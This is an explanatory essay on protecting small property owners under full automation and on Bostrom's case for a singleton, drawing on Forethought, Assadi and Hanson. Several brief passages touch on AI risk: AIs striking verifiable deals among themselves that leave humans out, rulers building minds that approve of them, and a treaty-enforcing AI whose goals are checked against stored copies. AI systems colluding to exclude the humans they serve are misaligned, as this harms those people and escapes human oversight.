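Hanson wanted people to buy insurance before machines take most jobs. An ordinary insurer might go bankrupt, because nearly all its customers would claim at once. One solution is to set the payout aside in advance. An exchange takes $1,000 of shares in a world index fund and issues two tickets. The holder of the first gets the shares if fewer than a fifth of adults have jobs at some point before 2050, and the holder of the second gets them otherwise. If traders see a 10 percent chance of such a collapse in employment, the first ticket should cost about $100, or more if they expect shares to soar when it happens. At $100 a ticket, a worker who spent $10,000 would receive shares now worth $100,000 if the collapse came.

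The people who most need this insurance have no savings to buy it. The trigger could also leave them without a payout, since a translator who lost her living while most adults still had jobs would get nothing. A worker who did receive a payout would become a shareholder like the couple and face the same problems.

In an April 2026 policy document, OpenAI proposed public safety nets that start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). These could cover people who cannot afford insurance premiums, but a legislature could repeal them just when they became expensive.

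### Fields, solar panels and foreign accounts

Owning land and energy equipment is the most direct protection against rising prices. The couple could add solar panels to their wheat field, although they would have to replace the panels after about 30 years. They would also need machines to work the field, which someone else may control. In 2022 Russian soldiers stole about $5 million of farm equipment from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that someone had locked it remotely. A manufacturer could use the same kind of lock against an owner.

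Land is also easy to find and impossible to move, so Japan's landlords could not shield theirs from the land reform after 1945. Spreading assets across countries protects against seizure by any one government. Suppose ten countries each have a 0.2 percent chance a year of seizing everything. A family with all its wealth in one of them has an 18 percent chance of losing it within a century. If the seizures are independent, a family with a tenth in each country should expect to lose about two of those tenths over the same period, but will almost certainly not lose everything.

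Assets held abroad may not be safe. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Millions of ordinary Russians also lost access to foreign shares because their investments passed through the same few European clearing houses. Foreign owners are convenient targets because they usually can't vote in the country where their assets are held.

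### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, which could pay for grants and public funds. They think full automation would make redistribution easier in some ways. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

According to the earlier growth formula, someone who spends 3 percent of her wealth a year falls behind people who reinvest everything unless their annual wealth tax rate is 3 percentage points higher than hers. With a 30 percent return, a 3 percent tax would leave a full reinvestor with about 22 percent of the wealth he would otherwise have had after 50 years. The tax would also slow the whole economy, since capital accumulation would be driving growth. The slowdown would be smaller if the people who received the revenue invested some of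 it.

Trammell and Patel considered gentler taxes and found them insufficient. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in their simplest model, but ownership would still become concentrated. A tax on natural resources cannot raise more than resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income today. They like inheritance taxes because people would have spent about half of what they leave if they had lived longer, so taxing it discourages less saving. They would combine these taxes with subsidies for small inheritances and perhaps a payment to every baby. Zvi replied that very rich people, or AIs, might not die.

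Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on AI use. Their token tax would add, for example, 10 percent to the price of an AI service sold to a final customer. Cloud companies would check how much text the model processed and report the tax due. Each country would collect the tax where people used the AI, so a government could raise money even if the AI companies and their data centres were abroad. The tax would do little for countries whose people could afford hardly any AI. It would also fund people's incomes rather than give them ownership.

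People who received capital could still spend it all, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to set a maximum spending rate. They compare this to Social Security, which Americans cannot withdraw while young. A limit works only for people who own enough to live on the share they may spend. With $20,000 and a limit of 5 percent, a person could spend only $1,000 a year and would starve with most of the money unspent. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rate, to keep the wealth of the thriftiest people from outgrowing everyone else's. Zvi objected that nobody could define spending clearly and that the rule might cause enormous waste.

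### The power to redistribute is the power to take

A tax that can take 3 percent a year from the richest owners needs a register of everything they own, officials who can value it, and enough force to collect. A later government could use all of this against the couple. Zvi described wealth taxes as the "nice" case of not respecting private property. A spending limit goes further in one respect, since it gives the state part of the control over money that people still own.

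An exemption for small owners would help only while lawmakers maintained it. If the tax started at $10 million and the couple earned a 30 percent return, their wealth would exceed the threshold within ten years unless the threshold rose with the economy. Rates can also change quickly. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918.

Refusing to tax capital would not remove this danger, though. The political scientist Barry Weingast pointed out in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. The couple already need such a government to hold off much richer neighbours. Redistribution gives that government more officials and precedents, but if it pays out in capital, it also creates millions of new owners with a reason to oppose seizure. On balance, a broad grant seems likely to make small holdings safer,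 as long as the people who receive it still have some influence. Zvi argues that if they have none, redistribution amounts to charity from whoever is in charge.

### What governments and AI companies have proposed

OpenAI's April document called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described the ideas as early and exploratory. The document did not settle how to pay for the fund, but Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing companies above a certain valuation at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, after n years it would own this fraction of each company:

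$$1 - 1.025^{-n}$$

That is 22 percent after ten years and 50 percent after 28 years. New companies would start paying once they grew large enough, so the public would keep gaining a share of industries that do not exist today. This is one of the few proposals that deal directly with dilution, but it does so by diluting existing shareholders, including the couple.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in stock. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026) and to others when they reach that size (Newsday, 2026). His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give each American just over $1,000. Shared among everyone on Earth, the same money would come to about $42 each.

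The bill would probably cost the couple money. If a fifth of their $1 million were in these companies, they would lose $100,000 of stock. At a 5 percent return, that stock would have earned them $5,000 a year, and they would receive about $2,000 a year instead. A neighbour with no shares would gain $1,000 a year. The president would nominate and the Senate would confirm seven commissioners to vote the public's shares, so a few people would have great influence over the whole industry. Even so, in a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent of respondents supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund.

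OpenAI's own reported offer was much smaller, at 1 to 5 percent of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, 5 percent would be worth about $180 per American and pay each about $9 a year. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the concern that the government would then be regulating a company it partly owned. The government already has stakes in Intel and IBM (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), but citizens receive no dividend from them. Sanders's bill has not become law, and OpenAI's offer remains a proposal.

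Congress made one broad grant of capital in a 2025 tax law that created Trump Accounts. These hold index funds for American children and include $1,000 from the government for those born from 2025 to 2028. The Treasury had opened nearly 70 million accounts by October 2026, according to Asian Journal's *Treasury creates investment accounts for 60 million more children* (2026), though families must claim them before they can manage them. The accounts held more than $9 billion in December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is about $130 per account. Among private donors, SpaceX and Elon Musk promised two SpaceX shares to every active account, according to Revell's *Trump Accounts explained* (2026).

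Whether a $1,000 grant at birth could protect anyone depends almost entirely on returns. At 6.7 percent a year, the long-run return on American shares, it grows to about $3,200 in 18 years. At 30 percent it grows to about $112,000, which is more than the $83,000 someone would need at that return to spend $25,000 a year forever. A small grant could be enough if it arrived before a long boom, but adults who own nothing today don't receive one.

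In the table below, loss of control has the weakest protection, because most of these safeguards put another manager between people and their property.

| Safeguard | Taking | Dilution | Rising prices | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust with a spending limit | Stops creditors and swindlers, but not legislatures | Helps only if the trustee can buy into new firms | May pay too little when prices jump | Worse if the trustee is dishonest |
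| Inalienable minimum holding | Prevents bad sales and loss to creditors | Worse for a fixed asset, neutral for units in a broad fund | Helps if the holding is land or energy | Owner cannot sell to escape a bad manager |
| Public wealth fund | Many voters defend it, but one law could empty it | Strong if new firms must contribute shares | Weak unless it owns land and energy | Whoever votes the fund's shares gains power |
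| Capital grants | Create more owners who oppose seizure | Fade unless repeated | Weak | New owners depend on fund managers |
| Automation insurance | None | None after the payout | Helps if the payout grows with the economy | None |
| Own land and energy | Easy to find and tax | Wealth share may fall, but the harvest doesn't | Strong | Strong if the owner controls the machines |
| Assets in several countries | Strong against one government | Slight, through access to more new firms | Slight | Adds more custodians to trust |
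| Progressive capital tax | Itself a partial taking, which could grow | Slows the fall in small owners' share | Limits how far the richest can outbid others | Spreads voting power if it pays out in shares |
| Maximum spending rate | None | Leaves more capital to reinvest | Harmful if necessities cost more than the limit | Gives the state part of the control |

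## Is a singleton needed?

Every government safeguard, from a public wealth fund to a ban on selling land, lasts only as long as the government maintains it. A stronger neighbour could conquer the country, or investors could leave for places with lower taxes until the country could no longer afford the safeguard. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a singleton could escape both dangers, because it has no neighbours.

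### Bostrom's argument

In outline, Bostrom's argument has five steps.

1. Eudaemonic agents are less efficient than competitors, because they spend resources on things they value for their own sake.
2. Nobody can prevent competitors from arising.
3. Eudaemonic agents cannot protect themselves by private choice alone.
4. A country that protects them grows more slowly than countries that don't, so its rivals eventually overrun it, sideline it or force it to drop the policy.
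5. A singleton has no rivals, so it can protect them for as long as it lasts.

Bostrom thought nobody had a strong reason to believe or reject the first step, and he asked what would follow if it were true.

On the second step, he thought error-checking could make copies of digital minds almost perfect. But minds also change as they learn, upgrade themselves and combine with others, and only a completely static society could prevent that. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

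Governments would therefore have to change which way of life is more profitable, for example, by taxing minds that outsource their thinking and subsidising minds that do their own. Bostrom would leave harmless competitors alone. He thought unconscious robots that owned property might even help eudaemonic agents, if the robots added enough to total resources.

### Why private choice might fail

People who value leisure can already pay for it, so it isn't obvious why they would need a subsidy. Bostrom gave three reasons.

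The first is theft. Competitors might seize property openly, or get governments to pass laws that favour them. Eudaemonic agents might steal too, but Bostrom expected them, as the less productive side, to lose more than they gained.

Values may also drift. Suppose that in each generation 2 percent of eudaemonic agents become competitors, and 0.5 percent of competitors become eudaemonic. Even if both groups multiply equally fast, eudaemonic agents end up as a fifth of the population. If no competitors ever become eudaemonic, eudaemonic agents eventually disappear, even if nobody takes their property. Bostrom suggested "safety pacts", in which someone gives trusted friends, or a copy of herself, the power to undo changes to her mind that she would not have approved beforehand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve even subtle values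 perfectly far into the future. That would stop drift, but it would preserve cruel values as well as it preserved kind ones.

The last reason is free-riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic life survives, and a fund of $10 million could ensure it. If everyone paid $10, each would be $90 better off. But one person's $10 barely affects whether the fund succeeds, so each is tempted to keep it.

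Only theft threatens the retired couple themselves. They still have their fund if their grandchildren choose to become tireless workers, and they can still enjoy their way of life if nobody pays to conserve it. Drift and free-riding matter more to someone who, like Bostrom, wants eudaemonic agents to exist in a million years. A national government could solve the free-rider problem within its borders with an ordinary tax. To establish that the world needs a singleton, Bostrom has to show that such a government would lose to its rivals.

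### Joining the winning side

Bostrom allowed for one exception, in which some eudaemonic agents bargain for a place on the winning side of a war over resources. Such a war would probably not set all eudaemonic agents against all competitors, and alliances might include both. Eudaemonic agents would have the most to offer in a close contest. If two coalitions each had 49 percent of all military strength, a group with the other 2 percent could decide the war and demand a lot in return. The group would not have this leverage if one coalition already had 70 percent.

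After winning, humans often abandon their weaker allies. More advanced minds might let others scan and alter their motives, so that every member of an alliance could prove it would never defect. The eudaemonic members would then be permanently safe. Biological humans could not give that proof, so they would probably be left out, as they would be from the deals between AIs that Yudkowsky and Soares described.

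The exception doesn't avoid a singleton for long. A permanent alliance that has beaten all its rivals is a kind of singleton, as Bostrom pointed out. He considered the war a wasteful and risky way to reach an outcome that people could reach more directly.

### What slower growth costs

Suppose a country that protects leisure grows by 2 percent a year and its rival grows by 3 percent. The gap compounds as it does between an owner who spends part of her wealth and one who reinvests everything. If the countries start equal, the rival is 2.7 times as large after a century, 7.4 times after two centuries and about 150 times after five. The slower country's economy still grows more than sevenfold in the first century.

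The gap would open much sooner if growth sped up. A country that gives up a tenth of its growth rate halves in size relative to its rival each time the rival doubles ten times. Ten doublings take 150 years if the rival doubles every 15 years, and ten months if it doubles every month.

But leisure may reduce a country's income without reducing its growth rate. Germans worked about a quarter fewer hours than Americans in 2023. This lowers their income, but the gap does not widen each year if their hours stay the same and they adopt the same new technology. Trammell and Patel explain why automation could change this. As long as growth comes mainly from labour-saving inventions, saving less makes a country poorer but does not permanently slow its growth. Once machines can build more machines without workers, saving less reduces the growth rate itself. Bostrom's fourth step therefore describes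 today's world poorly but is much stronger under full automation.

The lead could also feed on itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an economy that grows faster as it gets larger:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and grows by 6 percent a year at first, while another starts with 40 and grows by 4 percent. After 16 years the first has reached 1,500 and the second 111. The larger country's share has risen from 60 to 93 percent, although the smaller one has nearly tripled its output. (The formula must fail soon after that, because it gives infinite output in the seventeenth year.)

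Trade and copying both make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Countries that are behind can copy the leader by taking a robot apart or training their AIs on the output of better ones. Forethought regarded copying as the most serious obstacle, since to prevent it the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. Copying would also help a country that protects leisure, but it could not make up for a low rate of saving.

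### Does a small country get conquered?

The American economy is several hundred thousand times as large as Tuvalu's, and Tuvalu is still independent. For an attacker that wants only profit, conquest pays if

$$vP > aD$$

An attack is profitable if vP > aD, where P is the value of the smaller country's property, v is the fraction that would survive a war in usable form, D is what the country has spent on defences, and a is what an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defences. Suppose the property is worth $500 billion, half of it would survive, and the defences cost $20 billion. If a is 10, an attacker spends $200 billion to gain $250 billion. If a is 15, the attack costs $300 billion and loses money. Under this formula, the attacker's size does not affect whether the attack is profitable.

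Size still matters, because a large attacker can afford wars that a small one can't. Suppose two countries start out equal and spend the same fraction of their income on arms, but one grows one percentage point a year faster. If attack costs three times as much as defence, the faster-growing country can afford conquest after about 110 years. If attack costs a hundred times as much, it takes about 460 years. A fixed advantage for defenders therefore protects them for a time, but not permanently. A very large attacker may also not care about profit. The $300 billion war would take 30 percent of a year's output from a $1 trillion economy but only 0.03 percent from a $1,000 trillion economy, and an attacker that rich might spend that much to get rid of a nuisance.

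Assadi gives North Korea as an example of a poor country that a richer neighbour can't ignore. He put its economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, and South Korea's central bank has put it closer to a sixtieth. Yet North Korea has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. He also mentions the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whom the ocean protected until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. This protection required nothing of the islanders, but they couldn't control when it would end.

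Tuvalu relies on a rule against conquest that stronger countries have mostly followed, since it has no nuclear weapons and ships can cross the ocean around it. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that violent takeovers of whole states became rare after 1945. That is encouraging, but the rule is only about eighty years old, and the most powerful countries of the period helped uphold it.

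A country might give up its protections even if nobody attacked it. Bostrom thought that governments that expected to be overtaken would cut back on eudaemonic policies in advance.

### Capital that can leave

Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of machinery in two countries. One raises its taxes, and from then on she puts all new investment in the other, including replacements for machines that wear out. The low-tax country has twice as much of her machinery after this many years:

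$$t = \frac{\ln 1.5}{r+\delta}$$

Here r is the net return, all of which she reinvests, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out or become obsolete. If r is 5 percent, the shift takes eight years when machines last forever and 14 months when they lose 30 percent of their value each year. If r is 100 percent, it takes less than five months even when machines last forever.

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile, partly for this reason. Robot factories also would not need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere. They might even operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

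Governments can sometimes pressure tax havens into cooperating. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. This worked because the United States was far larger than Switzerland. Trammell and Patel warn that an automated tax haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Agreements among large countries are also fragile. In 2021 more than 130 governments backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals' profits, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules.

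Tax competition would hurt people who live on public payments more than it would hurt the couple, whose fund could also move its money to another country. It would also give the couple some protection, because a government that took too much would drive its tax base away. A world government that ended tax competition could pay for generous safety nets, but it could also confiscate property without losing any investment to other countries.

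### Space that nobody owns

Even if every court on Earth enforced property rights perfectly, almost all the resources within reach would still have no owner, because they are in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory there. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract in space, but no treaty divides up the sunlight or the asteroids.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled an unregulated race to settle the stars. Colonists send out "seeds", and the first to land at a star keeps it. Hanson thought property rights in empty star systems would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Eventually, the front of the expansion consists only of those who sacrificed everything else for speed. They use so many resources on launches that, on average, just one seed from each star survives to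 settle another. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

A race within the solar system would at least end, which limits how much the slower side can lose. Energy use can double only about 44 times from today's level before it reaches the Sun's whole output. Suppose two groups start equal, and one gives up a tenth of its growth rate for leisure. When the other has doubled its energy use 44 times, the slower group has doubled its own about 40 times and holds roughly 5 percent of the Sun's output. If it can defend that share, it still has about 100 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

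Eudaemonic agents might do even better by racing as hard as everyone else and relaxing afterwards. Assadi describes this strategy and notes that it requires people to give up enjoyment now for benefits far in the future. They would have to live as competitors in the meantime, unless they could send machines to race for them.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if powers divided the solar system while it lasted. If one country produced 90 percent of world output at that time, and claims matched output, others could never catch up by copying its technology. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore suggests restricting or delaying such claims. A delay would work only if every power able to reach space accepted it.

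### Three ways to keep order

A world government, a legal code that many powers share, and independent powers held back by deterrence would each handle these dangers differently.

| Danger | World government | Shared legal code | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure by a stronger power | Can stop any thief except itself | Members punish thieves while they are jointly stronger | Attack must cost more than it gains |
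| Falling behind in growth | No outside rival | Safe until one member outgrows the rest | Safe until an attacker can afford the war |
| Capital flight | Nowhere to go, except beyond its reach | Continues unless the code sets minimum taxes | Continues, and limits what each power can take |
| Unclaimed space | Can divide it in advance | Needs agreed claims and inspections | Goes to whoever arrives and holds it |
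| Cruel or mistaken rulers | No refuge | Refuge with other members | Refuge with other powers |

People have made shared codes work without a ruler. Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. But they lived in one town and had similar boats, whereas a code among future powers would have to bind members that were growing at different rates and could hide what they built.

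Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how two countries could use AI to enforce a treaty. They would train an AI to understand the treaty and to have the goal of enforcing it. All military and police machines on both sides would obey the treaty and refer disputes to that AI. The countries would keep copies of the original AI in several places and use them to check that later versions had the same goals. Each side would also need to inspect the other's machines closely enough to rule out a secret army.

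Inspection is the hard part. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to hide a deliberate flaw in software for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Each country could also deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the treaty. But someone would have to hold the money safely, and a country that expected to gain the whole solar system by breaking the treaty might be willing to lose its deposit.

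Deterrence needs the least trust, but one failure could kill everyone. An essay in Nautilus argued that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replied that this picture of space as a war of all against all was largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay a good future. There is no experience of independent powers spread across a solar system to support either view.

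### When is a code a singleton?

The shared code may itself be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition includes a self-enforcing code if it is detailed enough to coordinate world society. Such a code could spread by requiring its followers to treat each other better than they treat everyone else, until the rest joined out of self-interest. People who say "we need a singleton" might therefore want the same thing as people who say "we need only a law that everyone keeps". Assadi finds the line unclear even in real cases, and could not tell whether the United States was one state or many from 1781 to 1789, when its members had only a loose confederation.

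But part of the disagreement is substantive. Suppose a code bans only theft, and one member starts with a fifth of all power, which grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. After about 140 years, that member has half of all power, and the others can no longer be sure of punishing it. To prevent this, the code would have to govern how fast members grow, what they tax or what they claim in space. It would then probably be detailed enough for Bostrom to call it a singleton.

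The faster member might still hold back. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Those 51 might worry that 26 of them would then do the same to the remaining 25. Assadi expects the same fear to protect weak owners among AIs. Forethought doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent further splits.

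The open questions are whether protecting leisure slows growth year after year, whether defence will continue to take fewer resources than attack, and whether a ban on theft can outlast large shifts in power. If a ban can outlast such shifts, that would undermine Bostrom's case as far as the couple's survival is concerned, but it would not achieve his wider aim of stopping competitors from taking everything that nobody owns yet.

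### A world with no exit

About three and a half million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. They lost their property but could start again under a different government. Nobody could do that under a singleton that had turned against them. Bostrom listed other things that limit the damage when one country goes wrong. Rivals can overtake it or intervene, useful inventions can reach it from abroad, and its people can see that others live better.

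In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan argued that a global dictatorship might be more stable than earlier dictatorships. It could let its economy stagnate without falling behind rivals, so it could ban all change, which is easier than banning only the changes that threaten the regime. Hanson has suggested that even a well-meaning world government might "rot", as old companies and legal systems seem to, because no competitor would force it to reform.

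Advanced technology could make a bad start permanent. Forethought's essay on path-dependence describes rulers who can be sure of power for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Seven such periods add up to more than a thousand years. The rulers might not need to spy on their subjects, because they could design new minds that approved of them. People who seize power are also more likely than most to be cruel.

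Whether a singleton is worth the gamble depends on how long someone hopes to live. Suppose owners in a world of independent countries face a 0.2 percent chance of ruin each year, while a singleton has a 50 percent chance of ruining them at its founding and is safe after that.

| Period | Chance of avoiding ruin with independent countries | Chance of avoiding ruin with a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 94% | 50% |
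| 100 years | 82% | 50% |
| 350 years | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 14% | 50% |

A couple who expect thirty years of retirement should refuse this gamble, but beings that don't age might accept it. The numbers are invented, and a real singleton would also carry some risk after its founding. Still, the example shows why people with different time horizons could disagree about a singleton even if they agreed about all the risks.

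Bostrom thought that good design could reduce the danger. A singleton might do little more than enforce a few background rules, so that most people hardly noticed it. It could also preserve a variety of societies within its borders, so that people could compare their own government with others and move if they wished. These protections would depend on the singleton itself, since nobody outside could enforce them.

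### How likely is a world order?

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. Assadi accepts the trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life.

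Assadi asks how likely an "evolutionary future" is, meaning one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He names three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If at least one of them is necessary, then

$$P(E) \geq P(\bar W)\times P(\bar C \mid \bar W)\times P(\bar D \mid \bar W, \bar C)$$

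E is an evolutionary future, and the terms on the right are the chances of no world government, no strong coordination given that, and no strong defensive advantage given both. Assadi gives no estimates of his own. If each chance were 50 percent, an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5 percent likely. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be below about 22 percent to bring that minimum below 1 percent. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires quite confident beliefs about the distant future.

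The couple could survive an evolutionary future. By Assadi's definition, such a future can be good or bad, and owners might live comfortably in a world that nobody chose. Conversely, a world government could prevent an evolutionary future by choosing a different future that excluded the couple.

Assadi thinks promoting cooperation among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government, which risks global tyranny. Bostrom was also cautious. He wrote that even if only a singleton could prevent the worst outcomes, which policies to promote today is a separate question.
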